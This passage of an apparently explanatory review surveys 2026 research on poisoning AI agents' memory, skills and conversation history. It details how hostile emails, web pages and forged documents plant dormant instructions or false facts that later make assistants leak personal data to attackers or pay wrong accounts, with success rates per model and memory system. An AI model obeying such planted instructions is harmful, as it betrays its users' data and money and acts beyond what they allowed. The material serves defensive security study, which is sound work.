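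The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Claude's rate is far higher than the 6.5% in the table because the researchers had picked these attacks from those that had already succeeded in simulation. The live test shows that such attacks also work on the real products, but it doesn't estimate how often a new attack would.

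### From a saved memory to a changed response

In the retrieval test, another model chose which stored memories to add to the new conversation's context. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six assistants.

| | Behaviour, related request | Behaviour, unrelated request | Action, related request | Action, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
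| Used, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The subject of a false memory therefore affects both whether it is retrieved and whether the assistant uses it. The retriever rarely selects a false memory about soft drinks for a question about tax, and if the memory reaches the context anyway, the assistant usually ignores it. ChatGPT loads every memory into every chat, but this helps an attacker little on unrelated subjects because the model is still unlikely to use an irrelevant memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they looked like a preference or requirement for the task. The assistant could then finish the user's task and follow the attacker's rule in the same response.

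Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of the action memories on related tasks, even though it would have refused to save most of them. In the MemPoison experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at keeping hostile advice out of memory than at ignoring it once stored. These two studies of different attacks suggest that a model's refusal to save a memory offers little protection once another component or an earlier model has saved it.

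The 60–89% figure measures how often the system used an action memory after retrieving it for a related task. The preprint's abstract states this correctly, but its introduction calls the figure a retrieval rate. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Pulipaka and colleagues describe it as a share of successful injections, which would include memories that the system never retrieved. This error is small for related tasks, because retrieval almost always succeeded, but it would be large for unrelated tasks.

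Multiplying the three stages for GPT-5.5, with a memory tool, a behavioural memory and a related request, gives

$$0.998 \times 0.92 \times 0.54 \approx 0.50.$$

About half of these attacks would change a later conversation. If the assistant loaded every memory, the middle factor would be 1 and the product about 0.54. For an unrelated request, the product is zero because GPT-5.5 never used the memory in those tests. The 54% comes from only 100 conversations and has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Because of that margin alone, the estimate for the whole attack could be anywhere from 40% to 59%.

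Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a coupled test, which took the memory each attack had written and followed it through to a later session. For related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of behavioural tests, depending on the model, and in 3.0% to 66.0% of action tests. Multiplying the success rates of the separate stages for all six models gives similar ranges, 39% to 78% for behaviour and 4% to 79% for actions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is well inside the measured range, but the highest estimate for actions is 13 percentage points above the highest measured rate.

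One likely reason is that the separate tests of retrieval and use didn't start from memories the attack had written. Claude had saved too few action memories to test, so the researchers used a standard set for every model. They asked each model directly to save the false statement and kept its wording. If it refused, they used the wording of a more compliant model. A memory that arrives through a document may be vaguer or more cautious than one saved on direct request. The samples also differ. If the easiest memories to plant are the mildest and so change later actions less, multiplying averages from separate samples gives too high a result.

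Most of the estimates of use also depend on labels assigned by a language model. These matched human labels in 97.5% of the action tests. Agreement was weaker for the conversations, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, perhaps because an opinion's effect on an answer can be slight.

### Signs of the attack inside the model

Researchers can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.5, so Pulipaka and colleagues looked for internal signs of the attack in other models, including Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. They trained probes to separate documents containing the payload from clean ones. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random hostile document above a random clean one.

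A probe trained on one model failed on another (0.48 to 0.54) when the researchers only reduced both models' activations to a shared set of dimensions. The probe scored 0.74 to 0.85 when they first rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, so the models seem to represent the attack in partly similar ways. But the probes detected whether hostile text was present, which is easier than predicting whether the model will follow it, and they may have learned features of the researchers' own template.

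The attention analysis bears more directly on why a model obeys the payload. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each part of its input while it computes the next token. In every vulnerable model, the payload received more attention when the attack succeeded than when it failed. In Qwen, the payload averaged about 0.14% of total attention in successful attacks and 0.08% in failed ones. GPT-OSS-20B also gave the payload noticeable attention but never saved the memory, so attention alone isn't sufficient. The finding is a correlation. Ye and colleagues provided better evidence about causes when they restyled hostile text and its success rate fell.

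### Stored without being acted on

An assistant can keep a hostile instruction and appear safe because nobody has yet given it a task that would lead it to act on the instruction. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested this on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Leong is the sole author, and no one has independently replicated the work.

Each run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document store and save any it found. The store held a forged memorandum that required copies of all outgoing email to go to an outside address. Two sessions of ordinary work followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address. The false memory is easier to plant here than in *Hidden in Memory*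 because the user asks the agent to save rules, rather than only asking about the document.

Eighteen of the 29 models leaked in at least one run, and seven did so in at least nine runs out of ten. Three others often stored the address but never leaked, even after Leong increased the number of runs to 40. The user had asked only for a draft, and these models had sent almost no email to anyone, so they may not have been resisting the attack. Leong therefore ran a follow-up in which the user supplied the project news and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.1, which had leaked every time, served as a control.

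| Model | Stored the attacker's address, draft runs | Leaked when asked for a draft | Leaked when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The new request made two changes at once, supplying the content and authorising sending. The result still shows that the zeros in the draft column didn't come from a decision to reject the stored rule. Good behaviour on one kind of task is weak evidence of how an agent will use the same memory on another.

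The wording of the record mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol often saved the rule with a note to verify it first. Across the follow-up runs of Sol and Haiku, the agent leaked in 11 of the 17 cases where it had stored a plain instruction. It never leaked in the other 23, where it had stored a warning, a request for verification or nothing about the address. This fits the explanation for the gap in Pulipaka and colleagues' results, since a model that paraphrases an instruction when saving it can weaken the memory a later session receives.

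A simple test for a successful write can mislead. Gemini 3.7 Flash and two other versions of GPT-5.6 called the save tool in most runs but never stored the attacker's address, so counting tool calls would have wrongly classed them as compromised. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes stored the address, but only inside a security warning, so searching memory for it would have led to the same error.

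Leong also corrected an earlier version of the study, in which a bug in the memory tool had saved only a label and discarded the rule. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. A still earlier test of 21 models found no leaks in 210 runs because the document store was empty. Both errors would have made models look secure when they had never received the payload. The corrected results are still rough, since most models had only ten runs, and zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 28%.

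In another experiment, Leong disabled GPT-5.1's memory-recall tool for the last session, and the model still leaked in 74 of 99 runs. It searched the document store, found the forged memorandum again and followed it. When the agent could neither recall memories nor search documents, it didn't leak in any of 285 runs. These runs predate the bug fix, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the logs record which tool supplied the instruction. If Dana deleted a false memory but left the document that caused it in her files, her assistant could read the document again.

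### Four ways into memory

The template in *Hidden in Memory* includes a request for the assistant to save something. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways outside text can become a lasting record, most of which need no such request.

- The text tells the agent to save something, as in Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT. His attack on Gemini is a conditional version that waits for the user's reply.
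- The agent's standing instructions are to keep whatever seems useful, and the text looks useful. It may be a false fact, or a false record of a past success like those in MemoryGraft.
- The system condenses a long conversation into a summary and includes the hostile text, as Amazon Bedrock did.
- The agent turns a completed task into a skill, including a step that the attacker supplied.

Attacks through an agent's skills pose an unusual danger when the agent revises those skills itself. If the hostile step runs without an error, the agent may treat it as proven and build later versions of the skill around it.

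Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and software. For example, a developer may define only vaguely what is worth saving, or provide no check between the decision to save and the save itself. They built a benchmark of 3,240 cases and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. For each case, they recorded whether the agent saved the attacker's content and, if it did, whether a related request in a new session produced the effect the attacker intended. The second measure combines the retrieval and use stages of *Hidden in Memory*. In the table, "whole attack" is the product of the two published rates.

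| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: whole attack | Hermes Agent: saved | Hermes Agent: whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Command that waits for a reply | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Repetition, to survive summarising | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| False fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| False past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Hostile step in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |

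Multiplying is safer here than for GPT-5.5, because the researchers measured the later effect on the same cases that had produced a saved record.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences come from the software around it. Hermes Agent saves more readily and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the system instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a tool to do so. The features that help Hermes Agent remember its user's preferences also help an attacker. This comparison supports what Pulipaka and colleagues found when they moved GPT-5.5 between set-ups, and it is stronger evidence because it measured the whole attack.

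The researchers tested only one model, so the study can't show whether a more resistant one would narrow the gap between the two agents. For email, Slack and web pages, they placed the hostile text directly in the context, labeled as outside data, so they didn't test an agent fetching the content itself.

The restaurant's false bank account number would count as a false fact in this benchmark. Attacks of this type affected a later session in about 27% of cases with Hermes Agent and about 0.5% with OpenClaw.

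## Trojan Hippo: a stored instruction that waits for a sensitive subject

After an assistant saves a hostile instruction, its user may have dozens of ordinary conversations before one triggers it. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), also titled *Trojan Hippo Bench*, measured whether an attack still works after that delay. Against Dana, the attack would work like this.

1. A stranger sends Dana an email. It contains an instruction to pass on whatever she later says about one subject, here tax.
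2. Dana asks her assistant to go through her inbox. The email enters the context, and the instruction gets into the assistant's memory.
3. For weeks Dana asks about dinners and travel, and the assistant behaves normally.
4. Dana asks which expenses she can deduct, and mentions her employer, income and rent. The instruction is in the context along with her question.
5. The assistant uses its ordinary email tool to send her message to the attacker.

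The researchers tested five subjects: finance, health, law, tax and identity documents. Most people will eventually ask about their money or health, whereas AgentPoison needed an odd phrase that Dana would never type by accident. The message that sets off the attack also contains the data the attacker wants.

### Three things the agent must have

The attack needs an agent with persistent memory, a tool that reads content from outsiders, and a tool that can send data out. Email assistants often have all three, as do many browsing agents and messaging bots. A tool meant for another purpose can also send data out. Unit 42's travel assistant leaked booking details by opening a web address.

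These are preconditions for theft. An attacker who only wants to mislead Dana doesn't need the third, since a false medical history does its harm inside the conversation. Without the first, the attack is ordinary indirect injection, and the attacker can steal only what the agent can reach while it handles the email.

The attacker can't see whether the assistant has read the email or saved its text, and learns that the attack worked only when stolen data arrives. They can use a familiar-looking display name, but they can't send mail as Dana or alter messages from her real contacts.

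### How four kinds of memory treat the email

Das and colleagues gave the same email assistant four kinds of memory, one at a time.

- **Sliding window.** The system keeps the whole conversation history in the context and drops the oldest text when the window is full. The email stays there word for word until newer text pushes it out.
- **Retrieval store.** The system cuts past messages into chunks of 512 characters and fetches the eight closest to the user's current message. If a chunk boundary separates the subject from the action to take, a question about tax may bring back only half of the instruction.
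- **Explicit list.** As in ChatGPT, the agent adds entries through a memory tool and the whole list goes into the system instructions, so an entry never has to win a search. But the email must first get the agent to call the tool, which it has instructions to use when the user asks it to remember something.
- **Mem0.** The system reconciles newly extracted facts with older ones and later fetches the ten closest to the current message. The instruction has to survive the rewriting and then rank among those ten.

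The table gives the share of runs, after 100 harmless sessions, in which the attacker received all the personal data in the user's message.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails refined on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Retrieval store | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |

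Each rate comes from 20 test cases, four per subject, so a difference of five percentage points is one case. Because the rates cover the whole attack, they don't show whether GPT-5-mini with an explicit list declined to save the instruction or saved it and then ignored it. The 5% rate for Gemini without any memory is odd, and may come from the agent reopening the inbox and rereading the email.

Mem0's figures look surprising because AgentPoison succeeded in at most 2% of tests against the same system in the MemPoison experiments. The results differ because Das and colleagues refined their emails against Mem0 itself. They ran a separate automated search for every combination of subject and memory type, each with a varied pool of candidate emails. They then tested the best email from each search on conversation histories with names and wording the search had never used.

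The first two columns therefore estimate what a strong attacker could do after practising on a replica of the agent. The last column is a rough guide to what happens when the replica runs a different model. Emails refined on GPT-5-mini still worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 with a retrieval store, but never with Mem0. GPT-5 is also the stronger model, so the drop may partly reflect better resistance. Das and colleagues suggest that Mem0 and the explicit list need text in a more exact format, and expect that refining the emails on GPT-5 would raise the attack's success rates against it.

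They also tried four defences, which cut most of the rates to 5% or less but stopped the assistant from doing some ordinary work.

### A hundred sessions later

On Gemini, the attack's success rate was already high when the sensitive question came directly after the poisoning, and it varied over the next 100 sessions without steadily declining. To find out why it varied, the researchers shuffled the 100 harmless sessions into 20 random orders and repeated the test with two kinds of memory. With the sliding window, 14 orders gave a success rate of 100% and the other six gave much lower rates. The 100% in the table therefore partly reflects the order the researchers happened to use, and the average over all 20 orders must be lower.

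With the retrieval store, the results had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The maximum possible is about 50, so many of the orders must have produced rates near 0% or 100%. Whether Dana loses her tax details may depend on what she talked about in between, which neither she nor the attacker would think to control.

The paper's claim that the attack persists "across arbitrarily many benign sessions" goes further than a test of 100. For a sliding window, it can't be right. If the window holds $L$ tokens and each session adds about $s$, text that nothing repeats will last for roughly

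$$n \approx \frac{L}{s}$$

sessions. With 200,000 tokens and 4,000 per session, both invented figures, the email would be gone after about 50. Gemini's result means that 100 sessions were too few to push it out.

### A payload that renews itself

An attacker can escape this limit if the agent keeps making new copies of the instructions. In *Zombie Agents*, a web agent reads a hostile page during a harmless task, and the instructions on the page include returning there before taking any further action. Each visit adds a new copy at the newest end of the window, so a recent copy always remains.

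The researchers ran the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent had three tasks that led it to the page, then 20 unrelated ones. The renewing payload was still in the window after every task, whereas ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled.

The attacker has to keep the page online for this to work. If the site disappears or the agent's operator blocks it, renewal should stop, and the last copy would age out like any other text. The Bedrock attack did not depend on its page staying available.

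A retrieval store is unlikely to return a hostile instruction when the query is unrelated to it. The attack in *Zombie Agents* gets around this by surrounding the instruction with sentences about many common subjects, so that most queries will be close to one of them. This version took far more effort. The agent was exposed to the hostile page over 300 rounds, with a database of 3,000 entries, and stored about 240 copies of the instruction. Those copies made up about 7% or 8% of the store, a far larger share than in the AgentPoison tests. When the system fetched 50 records for a later task, about 23 were hostile.

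Processing the memories before storage greatly weakened the attack. It succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the system stored the raw history, about 12% when the agent wrote reflections on it, and between 3% and 15% when the system distilled it into lessons. The paper argues that such processing is no real defence, because a payload that survives distillation can become a standing rule. That concern is fair when the attacker is a thief, who may need only one success in many rounds. Still, the drop is large, and the attack's designers hadn't refined its text against these forms of storage, whereas Das and colleagues refined theirs against Mem0.

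### Does it take hundreds of copies?

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) objects that the attack requires a retrieval-based agent to store the same payload hundreds of times, and that simple deduplication would defeat it.

The count is right for the retrieval test, but the objection doesn't apply to the sliding window, where three exposures were enough. Deduplication might help, but neither paper tested it. A program that deletes identical records might keep most of the 240 copies, because the sentences around the instruction differ. One that merges records with similar meanings could remove more. *Zombie Agents* also describes a medical agent and a shopping agent that a single exposure compromised, but gives no success rates.

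An attacker needs copies stored near every subject to affect every task, but only one record near the subject of tax to get Dana's tax details. Mem0 already merges duplicates, yet a single email still succeeded in 80% to 85% of the tests by Das and colleagues.

Torres and colleagues show the same thing with their attack, GhostWriter. In one example, an email falsely claims that one of the user's colleagues has a new address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the assistant needs to look up the address, finds the false one, and sends the message to the attacker.

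They wrote 16 such scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, and tried them on five memory systems with four models. Each memory already held a simulated working week of messages and meetings. The attack emails used wording close to the request the attacker expected, to make retrieval more likely. The attacker refined this wording with a different embedding model from the one the agents used.

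On average, the systems stored the payload in about 98% of tests. This high rate is unsurprising because these agents automatically process every incoming message and save something from each one. The average activation rate was about 60%, and the lowest was 28%, for ExpeL running on Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL treats its records as examples of past work instead of facts, which may have made the model less likely to rely on them. The paper describes activation as what happens after retrieval, so if the 60% covers only cases where the payload was retrieved, the rate for the whole attack is somewhat lower.

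In the same study, Torres and colleagues also planted an ordinary injection from AgentDojo, with nothing in its wording to connect it to a future request. The systems readily stored both this injection and GhostWriter's emails, at about the same rate. But the injection led to harm in later tasks at most 16.7% of the time, and never in some set-ups, mainly because the systems seldom retrieved it.

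Their procedure follows one payload with one test request, so it provides little evidence of how long a payload lasts. Measuring that requires an agent to keep working after the poisoning and add to its memory with every new task.

### Poison carried from task to task

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. It combines AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Memory carries over from one session to the next, as do changes to files and accounts. The system retrieves memories before each task and updates them afterwards.

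The attacker can add text only once, to a single tool result, by default in the first session. In banking tasks, for example, the attacker tries to make the agent transfer $10 to the attacker's account. The researchers then measure how often the system retrieves the text for later tasks and how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Four of the five memory systems stored some form of the text in at least 97% of runs. Mem0 stored it in 61%, perhaps because its extractor dropped the text in the other runs. With unrefined text and GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

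An automated search then rewrote the text for each system, using separate practice tasks. The first three columns of the table show results with the rewritten text in sequences limited to one kind of work. The last column is from a harder test, where sequences mixed all four kinds of work and the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Later tasks with harm | Sequences with any later harm | Sequences with any later harm, mixed work and earlier history |
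|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% | 71% | 31% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% | 67% | 45% |
| Letta | 72% | 46% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 21% | 40% | 22% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% | 30% | 13% |

Graphiti stored the hostile text every time but returned it least often. It keeps the full record of a session, but its search returns only the facts about people and things that it derives from that record. In one run that the researchers inspected, the stored record contained the hostile text word for word, but the retrieved facts left it out. Memora, by contrast, can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the session that produced it, and so retrieve hostile text that its search hadn't selected.

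Mem0's 21% is far below the 80% and 85% in the Trojan Hippo tests, but the two studies measured different things. Das and colleagues asked one question about the subject that was meant to trigger their email's instruction. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many that gave the agent little reason to act on the attacker's text.

Letta's results show how much a payload's survival can depend on when it arrives. Letta loads a small core memory into every session. In sequences of mixed work that began with no history, it still retrieved the text for more than half of the tasks after 30 sessions, and about 15% of tasks ended in harm throughout. With the other four systems, harm became rarer as the sequence went on. But when Letta's memory already held the 48 conversations, it retrieved the text for only 8% of later tasks, and none of the 124 runs ended in later harm. Yang and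 colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core. In the Trojan Hippo tests, the 100 harmless sessions all came after the email. An assistant that Dana has used for a year may be harder to poison than a new one, at least with some kinds of memory.

The benchmark also tracks where each hostile memory came from. Session records exclude retrieved memories, so the system can't copy them directly into new entries, but hostile content still spread. When an agent carries out the attacker's instruction, the session record includes that action, and the memory system may save it as something the agent normally does. Some systems also rewrite older entries when new material arrives.

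At least one entry that had become hostile after the original session appeared in 18% to 40% of poisoned retrievals with unrefined text, and in 37% to 63% with refined text. The payload in *Zombie Agents* had an explicit instruction to renew itself, but here the agent copied the payload through its ordinary record-keeping. Yang and colleagues think that several agreeing memories make an instruction look like established practice. This is plausible, but a more persuasive text would also produce both more copies and more harm, even if neither caused the other. The counts depend on a language model's judgement of which entries contain the payload.

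With GLM-5.3-Flash as the model, Letta retrieved the refined text for every later task, but only 15% of those tasks ended in harm.

The refinement also changed when the harm occurred. Unrefined text caused harm in 21% to 25% of runs during the task in which the agent first read it, which was more often than in an average later task for all five memory systems. Refined text caused harm more often in an average later task than in the first, again for all five. In A-MEM, for instance, it caused harm in 19% of first tasks and 44% of later ones. Some shift toward later harm is unsurprising, because the search had selected for it. But in A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, the refined text was also less likely than the original to cause harm in the first task, so a test that stopped there would have made it look safer than the original.

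## Plant, Persist, Trigger: the same harm attempted at once and after a delay

*Plant, Persist, Trigger*, by Li and colleagues, compares immediate and delayed harm using four versions of each case in its benchmark. In one, the agent is meant to do the harm during the request that brings in the hostile text. In the other three, the text stays in the agent's conversation history, memory or skills until a later request. Li and colleagues call the delayed kind a sleeper attack.

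### The definition

Let $s_t$ be the agent's state at the start of interaction $t$, and let $h_t$ be the record of that interaction: the user's request, the state, and every action with its result. When the interaction ends, the system updates the state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, h_t).$$

The function $f$ stands for anything that carries information forward, such as adding to the conversation history, saving a memory or revising a skill. Let $U(h_t)$ equal 1 if interaction $t$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. If the hostile text arrives in interaction $t$, a sleeper attack requires

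$$U(h_t) = 0, \qquad U(h_{t+k}) = 1 \quad \text{for some } k \geq 1.$$

The user's request in interaction $t+k$ must be harmless, and the stored text must cause the harm.

SpAIware meets this definition, but EchoLeak doesn't. A payload that makes an agent send money immediately and again the following week fails the first condition, although it does more damage than one that triggers only the later payment.

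Because $k$ is measured in interactions, a payload that waits within a single conversation also qualifies. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower category, cross-session stored prompt injection, in which the payload must survive into a new session.

It can be hard to decide whether the first interaction was safe. Li and colleagues call an interaction unsafe if the agent departs from the user's intended task, relies on false information, or breaks a safety or privacy constraint. If Dana asks for a summary of a web page and the agent also saves a stranger's instruction without telling her, it has arguably already departed from her task. The definition therefore works only if saving the text doesn't count as harm. A defender may count it as harm, since the save is a chance to catch the attack before anything worse happens.

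### Three payloads, three places to store them

The benchmark uses three attack strategies.

- **A dormant instruction.** In the paper's example, the hostile text tells the agent to look up the user's balance on Venmo, a payment app, and email it to the attacker the next time the agent uses its email tool.
- **An instruction that asks first.** The attacker may lack a detail that the harmful action requires. Suppose they want to redirect Dana's parcel but don't know the order number. The stored instruction makes the agent ask Dana for the number during a later request, as if it were a routine check, and then redirect the parcel.
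- **A corrupted fact.** The hostile text makes the agent replace a saved value, such as the restaurant's bank account number, which the agent uses when Dana later asks it to pay the deposit. Only the false number needs to remain in storage.

A payload stays in the conversation history without the agent doing anything further. To get into memory, it must make the agent call a memory tool, and to get into a skill, it must make the agent add a note to a skill file, such as the general one for payments. The benchmark's agent is told to read the relevant general skill before it uses a task tool, so the model is likely to see a note there when it is about to use that tool.

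### How the benchmark works

There are 162 cases for each kind of instruction and 150 for corrupted facts. With four versions of each case, that makes

$$4 \times (162 + 162 + 150) = 1{,}896$$

instances, and running them on seven models took 13,272 runs. The harms are unauthorised payments or purchases, takeover of accounts or systems, physical-world harm, and leaks of personal, financial or other sensitive data.

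For each case, a language model wrote a harmful goal and an innocent-looking user request that could later activate the payload. The researchers removed cases that the agent couldn't complete even when the user asked for the harmful action directly. In the main test, the activating request came immediately after the interaction that planted the payload.

DeepSeek-V3.2 simulates all the tools by inventing their results. It is instructed never to refuse a call and to report success where it can. It also plays the user when the agent asks a question, and usually supplies the detail requested. A real payment service might require a password or a confirmation, and a real user might wonder why the agent wants an order number.

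Li and colleagues judged success with fixed rules because they found language models unreliable at assessing whole runs. For a dormant instruction in memory, for example, a rule might require the agent to save the instruction, retrieve it in a later interaction, look up the private data and email it to the attacker's address, in that order. If any step is missing, the attack counts as a failure. Three models drafted and reviewed each rule. Two of them, Qwen3.5-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models tested, but they didn't score the runs. The researchers also did a human audit.

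Strict rules for counting an attack as successful can miss harm. In the data-leak cases with a dormant instruction in memory, the agent completed an outgoing action, such as sending an email, in 51% of runs, but only 29% of runs met every condition for success. Some of the other outgoing actions may have been harmless, while others may have leaked data without matching the expected sequence.

### Immediate and delayed success

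The table gives the average success rate over the seven models.

| Payload | Immediate attack | Waiting in session history | Waiting in skills | Waiting in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Instruction that asks first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 39.0% | 31.5% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 58.8% | 40.7% |

Averaged over the three storage locations, the delayed attack's success rates are about 33%, 32% and 56%. The paper's "Avg." columns include the immediate attack, so they aren't averages for delayed attacks alone. The delayed attack succeeded more often than the immediate one in 57 of the 63 combinations of model, payload and storage.

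The immediate and delayed attacks also differed in wording, so this doesn't prove that waiting makes an attack stronger. The immediate attack, adapted from InjecAgent, is a demand that the agent carry out a task before doing anything else. The stored instructions in the delayed attacks are disguised as unfinished requests from the user. Li and colleagues also refined the delayed attacks on a separate model, MiniMax-M2, and describe no such refinement for the immediate one. A model might resist the blunt demand but follow the disguised request even without a delay.

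The later requests were also written to activate the payload, which favoured the delayed attacks. In MemoryDojo, later requests suited the payload less, and unrefined text caused harm immediately more often than it did in an average later task. Even so, Li and colleagues show that a low score against immediate attacks doesn't establish safety against delayed ones.

### Why corrupted facts succeed more often

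The published counts for memory and skills make it possible to separate saving the payload from acting on it.

| Payload | Saved | Harm in the same session, once saved |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 83% | 43% |
| Instruction that asks first | 73% | 48% |
| Corrupted fact | 68% | 73% |

Agents saved corrupted facts less often than instructions, but were much more likely to act on the facts once saved. An agent that obeys a dormant instruction has to do something Dana didn't request, such as sending her balance to a stranger, whereas an agent that uses a corrupted fact makes the payment she requested with one wrong value. Li and colleagues point out that this looks like ordinary personalised help.

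An instruction that requires the agent to first ask the user for missing details can also fail at that step. Agents obtained all the details from the simulated user in about half of the delayed runs, and 62% of those runs ended in harm.

Counting immediate and delayed attacks together, the agent still completed the user's task in 78% of runs with a dormant instruction, compared with 29% with a corrupted fact. The lower figure is largely a matter of definition, because a payment to the wrong account can't also count as a correct payment. Dana might still get a message that the payment went through.

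The design gave corrupted facts several advantages. Each later request had to leave out exactly one important detail and refer to it as saved or on file. The researchers kept only scenarios that naturally made an agent check its memory and then call the intended tool. The agent's standing instructions also discouraged it from asking the user about parameters. If Dana had typed the restaurant's account number herself, the false one would have been much less useful to the attacker. The kinds of harm also differ, with account or system takeover making up 53% of the corrupted-fact cases but 21% of those with instructions.

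Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate benchmark. They ran 486 cases on five models in online shopping, travel and finance. In each case, the agent received hostile material and could save information. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation, and made a request without hostile material in a new session. Attacks aimed at planting false facts succeeded in 73.6% of tests on average, compared with 35.5% for those aimed at changing the agent's actions and 6.8% for those aimed at changing its preferences.

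Their design rules out the agent having reread the hostile text in its conversation history. The advantage of false facts also depends on the model. In travel, GPT-5-mini acted on every false fact and never took the attacker's extra action, while Llama 3.1 8B acted on only 22% of the false facts. In online shopping, DeepSeek V4 Pro was vulnerable to both kinds of attack, at rates of 100% and 93%.

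The low rate for preferences seems to conflict with *Hidden in Memory*, where false memories worked best when they looked like preferences or task requirements. However, Pulipaka and colleagues used an optimised template, and their category of useful memories included requirements such as where to upload a file. Xie and colleagues might have classed some of those as changes to actions.

Instructions can also work after an agent has stored them. *MemHarmBench* (2026), which tests attacks on users, project owners and outsiders, reports that stored instructions from outside content redirected the agent's decisions in 59% to 76% of eligible cases, depending on the agent and model. This is a conditional rate, so it should be compared with the 43% and 48% in the table above. However, the benchmarks count success differently, so the gap doesn't show that one set of agents is safer.

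### Why the order of the models changes

In the next table, the most vulnerable model in one column may be among the least vulnerable in another. Each rate comes from 150 or 162 tests, so chance can't explain the largest differences.

| Model | Instruction, session | Instruction, skills | Instruction, memory | False fact, session | False fact, skills | False fact, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
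| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 62.3% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 86.7% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.3% | 92.6% | 25.3% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1% | 57.4% | 21.6% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 0.0% | 25.3% | 66.0% | 39.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13.0% | 24.7% | 35.2% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 51.3% | 63.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 13.0% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 80.0% | 11.3% | 18.0% |

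GPT-5.4 never followed a dormant instruction that remained in the conversation, but it used a false fact placed there in about half of the tests. It may have learned to ignore commands in tool results, which wouldn't protect it from a false fact such as a wrong account number. It also followed about a third of the instructions once they were in its memory or skills, in notes that the agent itself had written. Li and colleagues suggest that models trust each kind of storage to a different degree.

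Some attack success rates are low because the model often didn't save the false information. Qwen3.5-Flash saved the false fact to a skill in only 11.3% of tests, but every test in which it did ended in harm. The same kind of attack succeeded 80% of the time through the conversation history, where the model didn't have to save anything.

The researchers also tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Against the smallest (4 billion parameters), attacks using false facts succeeded 88.0% of the time through the conversation and 1.3% through either skills or memory. Against the largest (32 billion), they succeeded 75.3% of the time through the conversation, 53.7% through skills and 18.7% through memory. The larger model was somewhat harder to deceive within a conversation, but it was better at using skills and memory and so more exposed to attacks through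 them. Ability had a similar effect in AgentDojo's 2024 results.

### A second chance in a new session

In the main test, the later request came in the same session as the hostile text, so the original tool result was still in the conversation even when the payload had been saved to memory or a skill. To see what happened without that result, Li and colleagues took the runs in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved the payload but not yet done the harm, and gave the agent another chance to do it in a new session.

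| Saved payload | Harm in the same session | Added by the new session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: dormant instruction | 41.0% | 44.6% | 85.6% |
| Memory: instruction that asks first | 29.1% | 11.9% | 41.1% |
| Memory: corrupted fact | 60.7% | 33.6% | 94.3% |
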